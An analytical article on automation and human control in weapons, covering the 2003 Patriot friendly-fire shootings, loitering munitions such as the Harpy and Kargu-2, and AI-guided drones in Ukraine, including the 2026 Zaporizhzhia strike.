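After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby and left the computers in automatic mode. The system could still classify threats, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which in effect became the command to fire.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, on the way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre that coordinated the batteries, and the centre marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for that battery and the troops it was protecting. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central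 Command found that each report made the soldiers at all three sites more confident in the other reports.

The tactical director at the centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. They were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. White, who was 30, radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and he tried to evade them. His father said in interviews, recounted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, that they destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later.

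Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, and the crews fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. He says the interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile when it got close and found White's jet instead. Hawley led the Army's later study of the human side of these shootings, so he was well placed to know, but his account is a personal one from 14 years afterwards. It fits Central Command's finding that soldiers broke the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status. If he is right and the same interference affected both radars, the agreement between the two batteries was little evidence that the missile was real.

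According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would discipline nobody. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

A human order set off this launch, and officers at a command centre and two batteries were involved. But if Hawley is right, the man who gave the order did not know that he was deciding to fire.

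### Forty-one thousand flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, published a short summary of a classified report on Patriot's performance in the war. Its task force had much praise for the system, reporting that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They almost certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

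The task force found that crews had learned to trust the software of a "largely automatic" system and had run the system in conditions that did not suit it. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, which made some 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field. If each had observed all 41,000 flights once, there would have been 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. No battery saw every flight, but a battery could observe the same aircraft many times, and the task force refers to millions of possible observations. If *N* is the number of observations and *p* the chance of a fatal mistake in each, the expected number of shootings is *N* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

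| Chance of a fatal mistake per observation | Expected shootings in 2.46 million observations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02 | 2% |

The two shootings correspond to about one mistake in 1.2 million observations. Few machines, and no people, are that reliable at difficult tasks. The rate would have to fall to about one in 23 million to reduce the chance of any such shooting in a war of this size to 10 per cent.

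The calculation treats the observations as independent, but they were not. A Tornado with a dead transponder answers none of the batteries that query it, so mistakes come in clusters. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast for any particular flight, but the clustering does not show that a very low error rate is low enough.

Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them killed friendly airmen. So when the system displayed a missile for a crew to shoot at, the chance that the target was friendly, or that there was no missile, was closer to one in five than one in a million. A crew that trusted the software because it was nearly always right would have underestimated that risk.

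The task force said Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. UPI (2003) describes one such exercise, which Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major, had studied for a master's thesis. With IFF and radio jammed, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly jets that strayed into their zones, and with IFF restored, the figure fell to 6 per cent. The batteries evidently relied mostly on IFF to tell friend from enemy, and even with it a stray pilot ran a considerable risk.

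### Why supervising takes more skill

Hawley argues that a soldier needs more experience to run an automated system than a manual one, although automation is attractive partly because it seems to require less. Once software handles the routine engagements, the operator is left with the unusual cases that it handles badly, such as a track that half fits a profile or a missing reply that might have an innocent cause. To spot such a case, the operator has to know how the software classifies tracks, where it tends to go wrong, and what else is flying nearby. A soldier would learn much of this by directing engagements by hand, but gets little practice watching a machine do it, and still has to take over when the decisions are hardest.

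After the shootings, the Army general Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, drawing on decades of research into people who monitor machines, answers that they mostly can't. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew in charge is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

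According to Hawley, the Army cut Patriot training after 1991 and put less experienced soldiers in the control stations because it was pleased with the system's record against Scuds. The military and Raytheon, which makes Patriot, had claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent in the Gulf War, but NBC News reported that Congress's auditors later found Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training before the 2003 war for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

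Hawley says he set out these dangers in a working paper in 1992, and that an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The laboratory published a version only in 2005, so outsiders cannot verify all of this. Still, his account has some credibility because he was criticising his own employer, and because the British board and the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of how crews had learned to trust the system.

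His argument implies that more training may not be enough if people are bad at supervising machines, and he admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for this job. He also puts some of the blame on how the Pentagon develops weapons, complaining that it fixes a weapon's requirements at the start and tests it with realistic crews only when it is too late to change much. *Machine Failing* (2024), in the Texas National Security Review, develops a similar theory of military accidents, and its four cases include the Patriot shootings and the Vincennes.

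Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode either. Operators who insisted on checking each track would be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and people on the ground could then die because the operators trusted the machine too little.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force made the quickest change. After White's death, it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get that approval, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Patriot units fired nothing more, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

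For the longer term, the task force recommended repairing Mode 4, providing safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving data links between air-defence systems, and changing software, displays and training to give operators more control. The British board's reviewing commander asked for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

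Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had added more oversight to engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Instructors put situations like those of 2003 into the training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classification. But courses were not much longer, the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient, and the Air Force still controlled every shot.

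The best later evidence on whether this worked is discouraging. Hawley writes that crews testing new Patriot software in operational tests were still making mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when a test departed from the script and they met something new. He gives no figures, so we cannot tell whether the mistakes had become rarer. An absence of further friendly-fire shootings in the field would not be strong evidence that the crews had improved either, because the Air Force's veto could also explain it.

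At least one further allegation concerns a different army. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, recalls the unconfirmed claim that a Patriot shot down one of Ukraine's first F-16s because units had failed to coordinate.

### Kuwait in March 2026

During the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E jets over Kuwait in a single incident, amid attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The phrase "air defenses" suggested a ground battery, and Newdick, writing the same day, found the case eerily similar to the two Patriot shootings of 2003.

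Later reporting points to a pilot instead. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that sources told CBS News a Kuwaiti fighter had hit the jets. *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a report by the publication The High Side, which cites current and former US Air Force officials and identifies the fighter as an F/A-18. These sources are unnamed, but by their account no Patriot or other ground battery fired the missiles.

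## Weapons that look for a target after launch: Harpy and Kargu-2

A loitering munition searches for targets over enemy territory, whereas Phalanx and Patriot crews wait for something to fly towards them. The person who launches a loitering munition may therefore not know what it will hit or when. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed one of the first, the Harpy, in the 1980s and 1990s, and designed it to pick its own targets. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, became better known in 2021, when news outlets reported that it might have killed people in Libya without a human order, though the evidence for this is weak.

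### How a Harpy finds a radar

An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect anything, and the signal reveals the radar's position. An anti-radiation missile, like the one the American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar in 2003, follows such a signal to its source. A crew that suspects an attack can switch the radar off until the missile's short flight is over, but a Harpy can stay overhead until the crew switches the radar on again.

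*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy works. Before launch, the operator chooses an area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy flies there along a preset route or by satellite navigation and circles. IAI says it can do this for up to nine hours. Its receiver compares incoming signals with the stored frequencies. When it finds a match, the Harpy dives at the transmitter and explodes. If the signal stops in time, the Harpy can break off the dive and go back to circling.

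So a person decides to destroy any radar of certain kinds in an area over some hours, and the sensor determines which radar is attacked and when. The Harpy therefore meets the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, although its design is decades old and does not depend on machine learning. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a Verge article in which James Vincent notes that IAI itself has called the Harpy "an autonomous weapon for all weather".

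Radars are among the safer things to let a weapon look for. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons at the University of Maryland, told Vincent that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. But a signal identifies the type of equipment, not its owner, and Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the S-300 air-defence system. Some airport radars transmit in the same broad frequency range as military ones. A good receiver can distinguish many of them by the length and timing of their pulses, but it cannot detect whether the crew has parked a mobile radar beside a hospital since the launch.

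IAI has sold the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, but little is known about its use in combat. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, listed a Harpy among the equipment that reached the government side in 2020 but named no supplier. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any force has used Harpies in an autonomous mode. In the early 2000s, IAI developed a data link for the weapon so that operators could designate targets remotely, so even a confirmed Harpy strike would not prove that the weapon had chosen its own target.

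### Harop

The Harpy's successor, the Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, gives the operator much more information through daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link. In its human-in-the-loop mode, it flies itself to a holding area, and then an operator directs it towards a target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. If something changes on the ground, the operator can call off the dive and try again.

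The Harop can also home in on radar signals, and IAI advertises its "autonomous platform operation". Bode and Watts think the Harop may be technically able to strike without a human assessment, even if its users keep a person in the loop.

Azerbaijan has used the Harop against Armenian forces. In April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenia's defence ministry said that one had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. It seems more likely that an operator watching the video chose the bus than that the weapon found it on its own, because a bus gives off no radar signal for the seeker to follow. But Time magazine later discussed the volunteers as possibly the first victims of a killer robot, and Bode and Watts consider the quality of human control in this strike an open question.

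In one case from the war of autumn 2020, Harops could more plausibly have acted alone. Azerbaijan reportedly converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them into range of Armenian air defences. When the radars began to track the biplanes, Harops picked up the signals and dived. They could have done this without supervision, as a Harpy would, but operators could equally have watched the video and approved each dive. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

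The Harop has been used in combat since then. In May 2025, Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops that India had launched, and India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars.

### The Kargu-2 and the UN report

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone from the Turkish state-owned company STM. It weighs 7 kilograms and attacks by diving into its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using a camera and image-recognition software.

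| | Harpy | Harop | Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can search for | Radar signals | Radar signals, and anything visible on camera | Anything visible on camera |
| Maximum range | 200 km | 200 km | 10 km |
| Maximum time in the air | 9 hours | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
| Area within range | About 126,000 km² | About 126,000 km² | About 314 km² |
| Operator's role, according to the maker | Sets the area and signals beforehand | Picks the target on video | Performs the strike (STM's wording since 2021) |

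The areas are circles with each weapon's maximum range as the radius, and an operator would normally set a much smaller search area. Judged by area and duration alone, a Harpy leaves people with far less control than a Kargu-2 does in any mode.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, has advertised machine-learning software that responds to targets such as a vehicle or a person. Recognising a fighter in a camera image is much harder than recognising a radar signal, and Kallenborn warned that such software might mistake a child for a soldier.

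In spring 2020, Libya's UN-recognised Government of National Accord, with Turkish weapons and advisers, drove the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. In a March 2021 report, the UN Panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which it said included the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

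That is a serious claim about how someone had set up the weapons, but it does not describe an attack. The Panel gave no date or place for a Kargu-2 strike and attributed no death to one. Because the Panel wrote "or", ordinary remotely piloted drones may have hit the convoys instead. A weapon that does not require a data link may also still have one connecting it to an operator. The Panel listed the Kargu-2 among the embargo violations as a transfer from Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020, which is evidence that the weapon was in Libya but does not show how anyone used it.

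Under the Red Cross definition, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon only if its software had searched for and picked the target. Even an attack without a link would not necessarily qualify, because the drone might have flown to coordinates that a person had entered, or followed a truck that an operator had marked on the screen before the signal dropped. The Panel seems to have meant that the software picked the target, since it used the word "find", but it did not explain how it knew.

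The Panel's sources for this part of its report were confidential military contacts, the UN mission in Libya, published studies, its own analysis and social media commentary. A footnote lists them together, so readers cannot tell which supported the sentence about programming. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the investigators worked mostly from a distance because of the war and Covid-19. It also expresses doubt that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic. The claim may still be right, since a military source who had seen crews program the drones could also have known, but nobody outside the Panel can check it.

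### How a capability became a killing

According to UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the report attracted wide attention only at the end of May 2021, after Kallenborn and the technology writer David Hambling had picked out the passage. Other outlets followed within days. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* raised the possibility of deaths, which the Panel had not reported. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* described the attack as possibly the first of its kind. Some coverage was more careful, such as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), which noted that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed.

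A misreading probably made the story more persuasive. In its next paragraph, the Panel used the phrase "significant casualties" for the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system that Haftar's side was losing to a combination of drones and loitering munitions. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* instead describes drones attacking a convoy and "causing significant casualties", and Vincent's otherwise cautious article also applies the phrase to Haftar's forces. Soldiers may well have died in the Pantsir vehicles, but the Panel did not say so, or say which weapon hit them.

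Specialists disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the attackers had used machine-learning systems to find targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was", which fits the Panel's wording better. He also pointed out that rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

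Many experts also told Vincent that an autonomous attack in Libya would not have been news, because weapons like the Harpy had existed for decades. That is a fair point about whether a weapon can select a target, but it is less convincing as a response to concerns about software that selects people from camera images, which would be a considerable step beyond homing in on a radar.

### What STM said before and after

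STM's advertising had made the story easy to believe. In a video from April 2018, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" and promised autonomous "fire-and-forget" attacks. The video appeared to show the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck before striking it. STM also advertised separate autonomous and manual modes.

After the UN report, STM changed its brochure to say that the operator fully performs the strike, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle", and that the autonomy is for navigation. The company's chief executive, whom The EurAsian Times names as Ozgur Guleryuz, said the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. A spokesperson later dismissed the information in the UN report as "speculative, unverified".

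Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself, probably in response to the publicity, and the timing supports this. The two descriptions are partly compatible. The "fire-and-forget" attack in the 2018 video required someone to enter the target's coordinates, so a person could have chosen the target even if no one supervised the last part of the flight. The later statements are harder to reconcile with a separate autonomous mode and software that responds to people. STM still advertises automatic target recognition, but Bode and Watts found no published specification of what it does.

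The Turkish official Ismail Demir defended the weapon on other grounds, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order, which ruled out such an attack. That procedure does not show what the drone's software allowed or how Libyan crews used the drone.

### Why the mode of an attack is hard to prove

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told Vincent. The airframe and the dive are the same in both modes, and the difference is in the software settings. A camera, a processor and a radio in the wreckage therefore don't show which mode was used. Even if the memory survives, as it has in some drones in Ukraine, and contains software that could select a target, the crew may not have switched that software on.

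Video is not much better evidence of whether an operator or the software started an attack. Footage from the drone's camera suggests that a link was working when the drone transmitted the pictures, but the operator may only have been watching an attack that the software had started. Footage from the ground shows only the dive and the explosion. Analysts of the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh compiled long lists of destroyed Armenian vehicles from pictures, but they often could not tell which type of loitering munition had hit a vehicle, let alone which mode it was in.

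Manufacturers have reasons to describe their weapons both as autonomous and as under human control. An army that expects jamming will pay for a weapon that works without a radio link, while critics and export officials want assurance that a person makes the decision to attack. According to a post published by the ICRC (2023), most manufacturers present the release of force as under an operator's control, but some also hint that their weapons could attack without one.

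Like STM, other manufacturers advertise both autonomy and human control. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says that it strikes targets an operator has designated. Poland's WB Group says that the operator of its Warmate has full control and bears full responsibility, but it advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" on the larger Warmate 2. Some of these descriptions may be compatible, since "autonomous" can refer to flying, following a marked target or choosing one. The public usually has to rely on the companies' brochures to work out which is meant, although a buyer can ask for a demonstration.

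The control station's recordings could provide better evidence by showing whether a link was open, what the operator saw, and whether anyone confirmed the target. But the force that launched the weapon holds them, and in Libya the Panel could not even get detailed answers from Turkey about its arms shipments.

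## Attack drones in the war in Ukraine

The UN's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya relied heavily on confidential sources, but investigators in Ukraine have recovered Russian attack drones with their computers intact and say they have read the code that specifies what the drones attack. They used this evidence to explain how a drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. With most attack drones in the war, however, a pilot picks the target on a video screen, and software takes over only near the end of the flight, if at all.

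### Why jamming favours onboard software

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones cause many of the deaths near the front. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and steers the drone by radio into a vehicle, a trench or a person. If the radio link fails on the way, the drone usually misses.

The radio link between pilot and drone is most likely to fail just before impact. As the drone descends, hills and trees can block the signal, and the drone gets closer to any jammer that protects the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot transmits with power *P* from a distance *d*, and the jammer with power *J* from a distance *e*, the jammer's signal at the drone is (*J*/*P*) × (*d*/*e*)² times as strong as the pilot's. Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful and the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone. The jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the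 pilot's when the drone is 1 kilometre from the jammer, and 2,500 times as strong at 200 metres. Radios can resist jamming, for example by hopping between frequencies, but the jammer's signal still gets stronger relative to the pilot's as the drone approaches.

One solution to jamming is software on the drone. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes machine vision as an adaptation to jamming and to drones losing their operator's signal before they reach the target. Another solution is fibre-optic wire. The drone unrolls the wire behind it, and jammers cannot affect the signal inside. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) describes spools of this wire at a Ukrainian arms exhibition. A third solution is satellite internet. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes the Zozulia,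 an attack drone the size of a small car, which people can pilot by satellite from anywhere in Ukraine. A crew member said that his unit's new drones "don't lose signal".

Jamming is a good reason to put software on a drone, but it does not by itself require the software to choose the target. An army can often keep a person in contact with the drone if it pays for a satellite terminal or accepts the limited length of a cable.

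### Who picks the object

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to its target. People often use the term for drones that differ greatly in how much say the operator has in choosing the target.

| What the software does | What a person decides | When a person last checks |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a target | Which object to hit | When the pilot marks the object on the video |
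| Proposes targets | Whether to accept an object that the software has marked | When the pilot confirms |
| Finds targets | Which area or site to attack, and which kinds of object | Before launch, or when contact with the drone ends |

Only a drone that finds its own target is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. The same camera and computer can serve all three purposes, so new software or a different setting may be enough to switch a drone from one purpose to another.

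The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to which row a Ukrainian drone belongs in. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy in law or policy. Its armed forces used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In their first fully unmanned operation, in December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

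### Software that holds a target

The software can hold a target by following an object in the picture, without identifying it. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software stores how that part of the image looks. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the best match, then steers the drone to keep the match in the centre. If the radio link fails, the drone continues towards the truck.

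Russia began using machine vision with its Lancet loitering munition in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine has since bought software modules that fit many kinds of drone. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. The figure does not separate drones that only keep track of a target from those that do more.

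CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs on average between five and ten drones for each successful strike without the software, and fewer than two with it. CSIS gives similar numbers for actual use, with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

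These figures are estimates from people in the field and in the industry, not results of a controlled trial. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the manufacturers sell the software. The two sets of numbers may agree because they come from the same people. CSIS summarizes the gain as "three to four times", although its own ranges allow anything from three and a half to eight times. A strike can count as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, even if it hits a neighboring house.

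Even a much smaller gain would strengthen the case for this kind of software, which makes the drone more likely to hit the object that the pilot picked and less likely to come down somewhere else. But the pilot can't call off the attack once the link has gone. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. Not much usually changes around a tank in a field in 11 seconds, but 36 seconds is long enough for a car to pull up beside it. The software could also lose a targeted truck behind smoke or trees and pick up a similar one on the other side, so that the drone hits a truck that nobody chose.

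Ukraine divides the work between operator and drone in the same way when it intercepts Russia's Shahed drones, which fly long distances to attack cities and power stations. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that a new generation of interceptor drones could carry out much of an interception on their own, according to Outlook India. An operator still selected the incoming drone and gave the command to engage it.

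The software also reduces the training soldiers need to fly an attack, from extensive flight training to between 30 minutes and a day, according to CSIS. Hawley's argument that Patriot crews learn little from watching a machine work gives some reason to worry about such short training. But the argument applies less well to FPV pilots, who make a simpler decision than a Patriot crew and see the target instead of a symbol.

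### Software that proposes targets

A drone that proposes targets uses automated target recognition to draw a box around an object, such as a tank, before the pilot has marked anything. In May 2026 Kramer reported that AI helped Ukrainian forces most with this task, for example when a pilot was looking for a camouflaged tank in a forest. He also said that the use of AI in Ukraine's weapons was still at a very early stage.

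According to CSIS, the software can recognise targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and at 2 kilometres in good conditions, up from 300 metres. CSIS also says the software can identify decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, though developers have to keep updating it as the enemy changes methods. These claims, too, come from a study based on interviews with users and makers.

Longer range helps the drone but makes the pilot's check harder, because objects look smaller on the screen. An object's width on the screen, in pixels, is *W* × *L* / (2 × *D* × tan(*θ*/2)), where *W* is the width of the picture in pixels, *L* the length of the object, *D* its distance and *θ* the camera's angle of view. With a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 30-degree view, a truck 7 metres long, seen from the side at 1 kilometre, is about 17 pixels wide.

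| Distance | Width of the truck on screen | Time to impact at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 56 pixels | 11 seconds |
| 1 km | 17 pixels | 36 seconds |
| 2 km | 8 pixels | 72 seconds |

Better cameras would give larger images, but the pilot would still have less time to decide as the target became clearer. At 2 kilometres the pilot has over a minute but sees only a smudge, and by the time the truck is clear enough to examine, at 300 metres, hardly any time is left. A pilot who confirms the target early could keep watching and break off the attack later if the link survives, but the software is designed for cases where the link is lost.

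CSIS says that operators can override the software and that engagement decisions "remain squarely in the human domain". This is based on how Ukrainian officials and manufacturers described the procedure, not on measurements of what pilots do when the software marks a possible target and the video feed is about to break up.

Ukraine is trying to improve recognition by sharing data. Through a programme called Avenger Labs, the defence ministry has let companies from allied countries train AI models on its battlefield recordings, on condition that Ukraine receives the models. Kramer reports that the ministry's library holds more than 5 million annotated videos and that about 20 companies had expressed interest. The minister's aides said the technology focuses mostly on identifying equipment rather than soldiers. But the library includes footage of people reacting as a drone closes in on them,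 for example by running or hiding, so it could also help train software to recognise people.

### Software that finds targets: the V2U

Russia has used the V2U, a loitering munition, in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The drone can apparently operate without the pilot's confirmation. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that hobbyists and companies use for robots and image recognition.

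The V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, as International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains. Ukraine's intelligence agency thinks Russia chose this method because Ukraine jams satellite navigation so effectively. The agency also says the V2U can select targets, which matters because navigation alone doesn't make a weapon autonomous.

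It is less clear how well it did so, or how often. Tom's Hardware describes months of "self-targeting trials", and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet that works in exile, writes that nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests of independent targeting. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on people. CSIS also wrote that year that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", but under its demanding definition, a system has to achieve its goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings with little or no supervision. A drone that falls well short of that can still pick out a truck and hit it, which would make it an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross sense, though it would probably work badly.

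Ukrainian investigators have since reported the same Nvidia computer in three other kinds of Russian weapon: the MS001 (an upgraded Shahed), the S-71M cruise missile and the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone. Tom's Hardware reports that the Jetson Orin series starts at $249 and that US export controls cover AI chips for data centres but not these small modules. As with the Kargu-2, the hardware alone does not show whether the software chose the target.

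### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine says that Russia began testing AI-guided Molniyas around Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. Before the fatal strike, Ukrainian forces recovered one that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna or video link. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's report *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry said that it flies between programmed waypoints, then searches for, identifies and attacks a target. The adviser identified its computer as a FlyCore FC-202 board, not a Jetson Orin, so Russia may have been testing more than one design. Mediafax also reports that Russia was apparently using the drones widely in the region.

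On 6 July, Russia sent a group of about six drones towards Zaporizhzhia as part of an attack in waves. People had directed one of them, a Molniya, at a petrol station. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two deaths and nine injuries.

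The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, after interviewing Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic specialists who examined the wreckage. They believe that the software took control as the drone approached the station and searched for a target among the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, sets out the evidence, some of which is much more informative than the rest.

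| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antennas, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody steered the drones by radio | The drones may have flown to fixed coordinates |
| A Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse video in flight | The computer may have handled only navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by sight | It may have had no means of choosing a target |
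| Code that lists classes of object to attack | The software could select an object | The software may not have found one before the crash |

A drone on a fibre-optic cable would also send no radio signals, but it would carry a spool, and the published accounts don't mention one. The code is therefore the important evidence, and investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. CSIS notes that Ukrainian developers usually encrypt theirs, because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but takes much longer to reproduce software it can't read.

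Outsiders could check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins, and said that it does not sell them in Russia and can't track them after sale. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Nvidia also could not tell from the photographs what the software on the modules did. The public depends on Ukrainian investigators for information about the code and for the claim that the drone that killed the civilians carried it.

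Ukraine is at war with Russia and benefits from showing that Russia uses such weapons against civilians, which is a reason to be cautious about the findings but hardly a reason to dismiss them. The investigators gave specific details that others could disprove if they had the drones, and Ukraine had described a Molniya without a radio link before anyone died in this attack. Zaporizhzhia's defenders also seem to believe what they told the newspaper, since, according to Tom's Hardware, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. An independent laboratory with access to the computer could resolve much of the remaining doubt.

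Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting, and the accounts by Meduza, Tom's Hardware and The Insider include no Russian response to the findings.

### What the software decided

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences in Zaporizhzhia, told The New York Times, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called a strike that killed three people the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting caused civilian deaths. Semafor shortened this in its headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), but Bondar's wording is better because the software does not seem to have picked these three people or the place where they died.

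People chose the petrol station as the target. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, which an attacker may not target unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The published accounts mention no military use of this station. If it had none, the attack was unlawful from the moment someone programmed the route, and would have been just as unlawful if a pilot had watched the video and controlled the drone in its last seconds.

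The drone then crashed before it reached whatever it was aiming at. This looks like a navigation failure, and a drone on a fixed course to the station could have hit the same wall. But a pilot watching live video might have steered over the building, or seen the people beside it and turned away, if the pilot wanted to avoid them. Jamming might have brought down a piloted drone earlier, but this one had no pilot link to jam.

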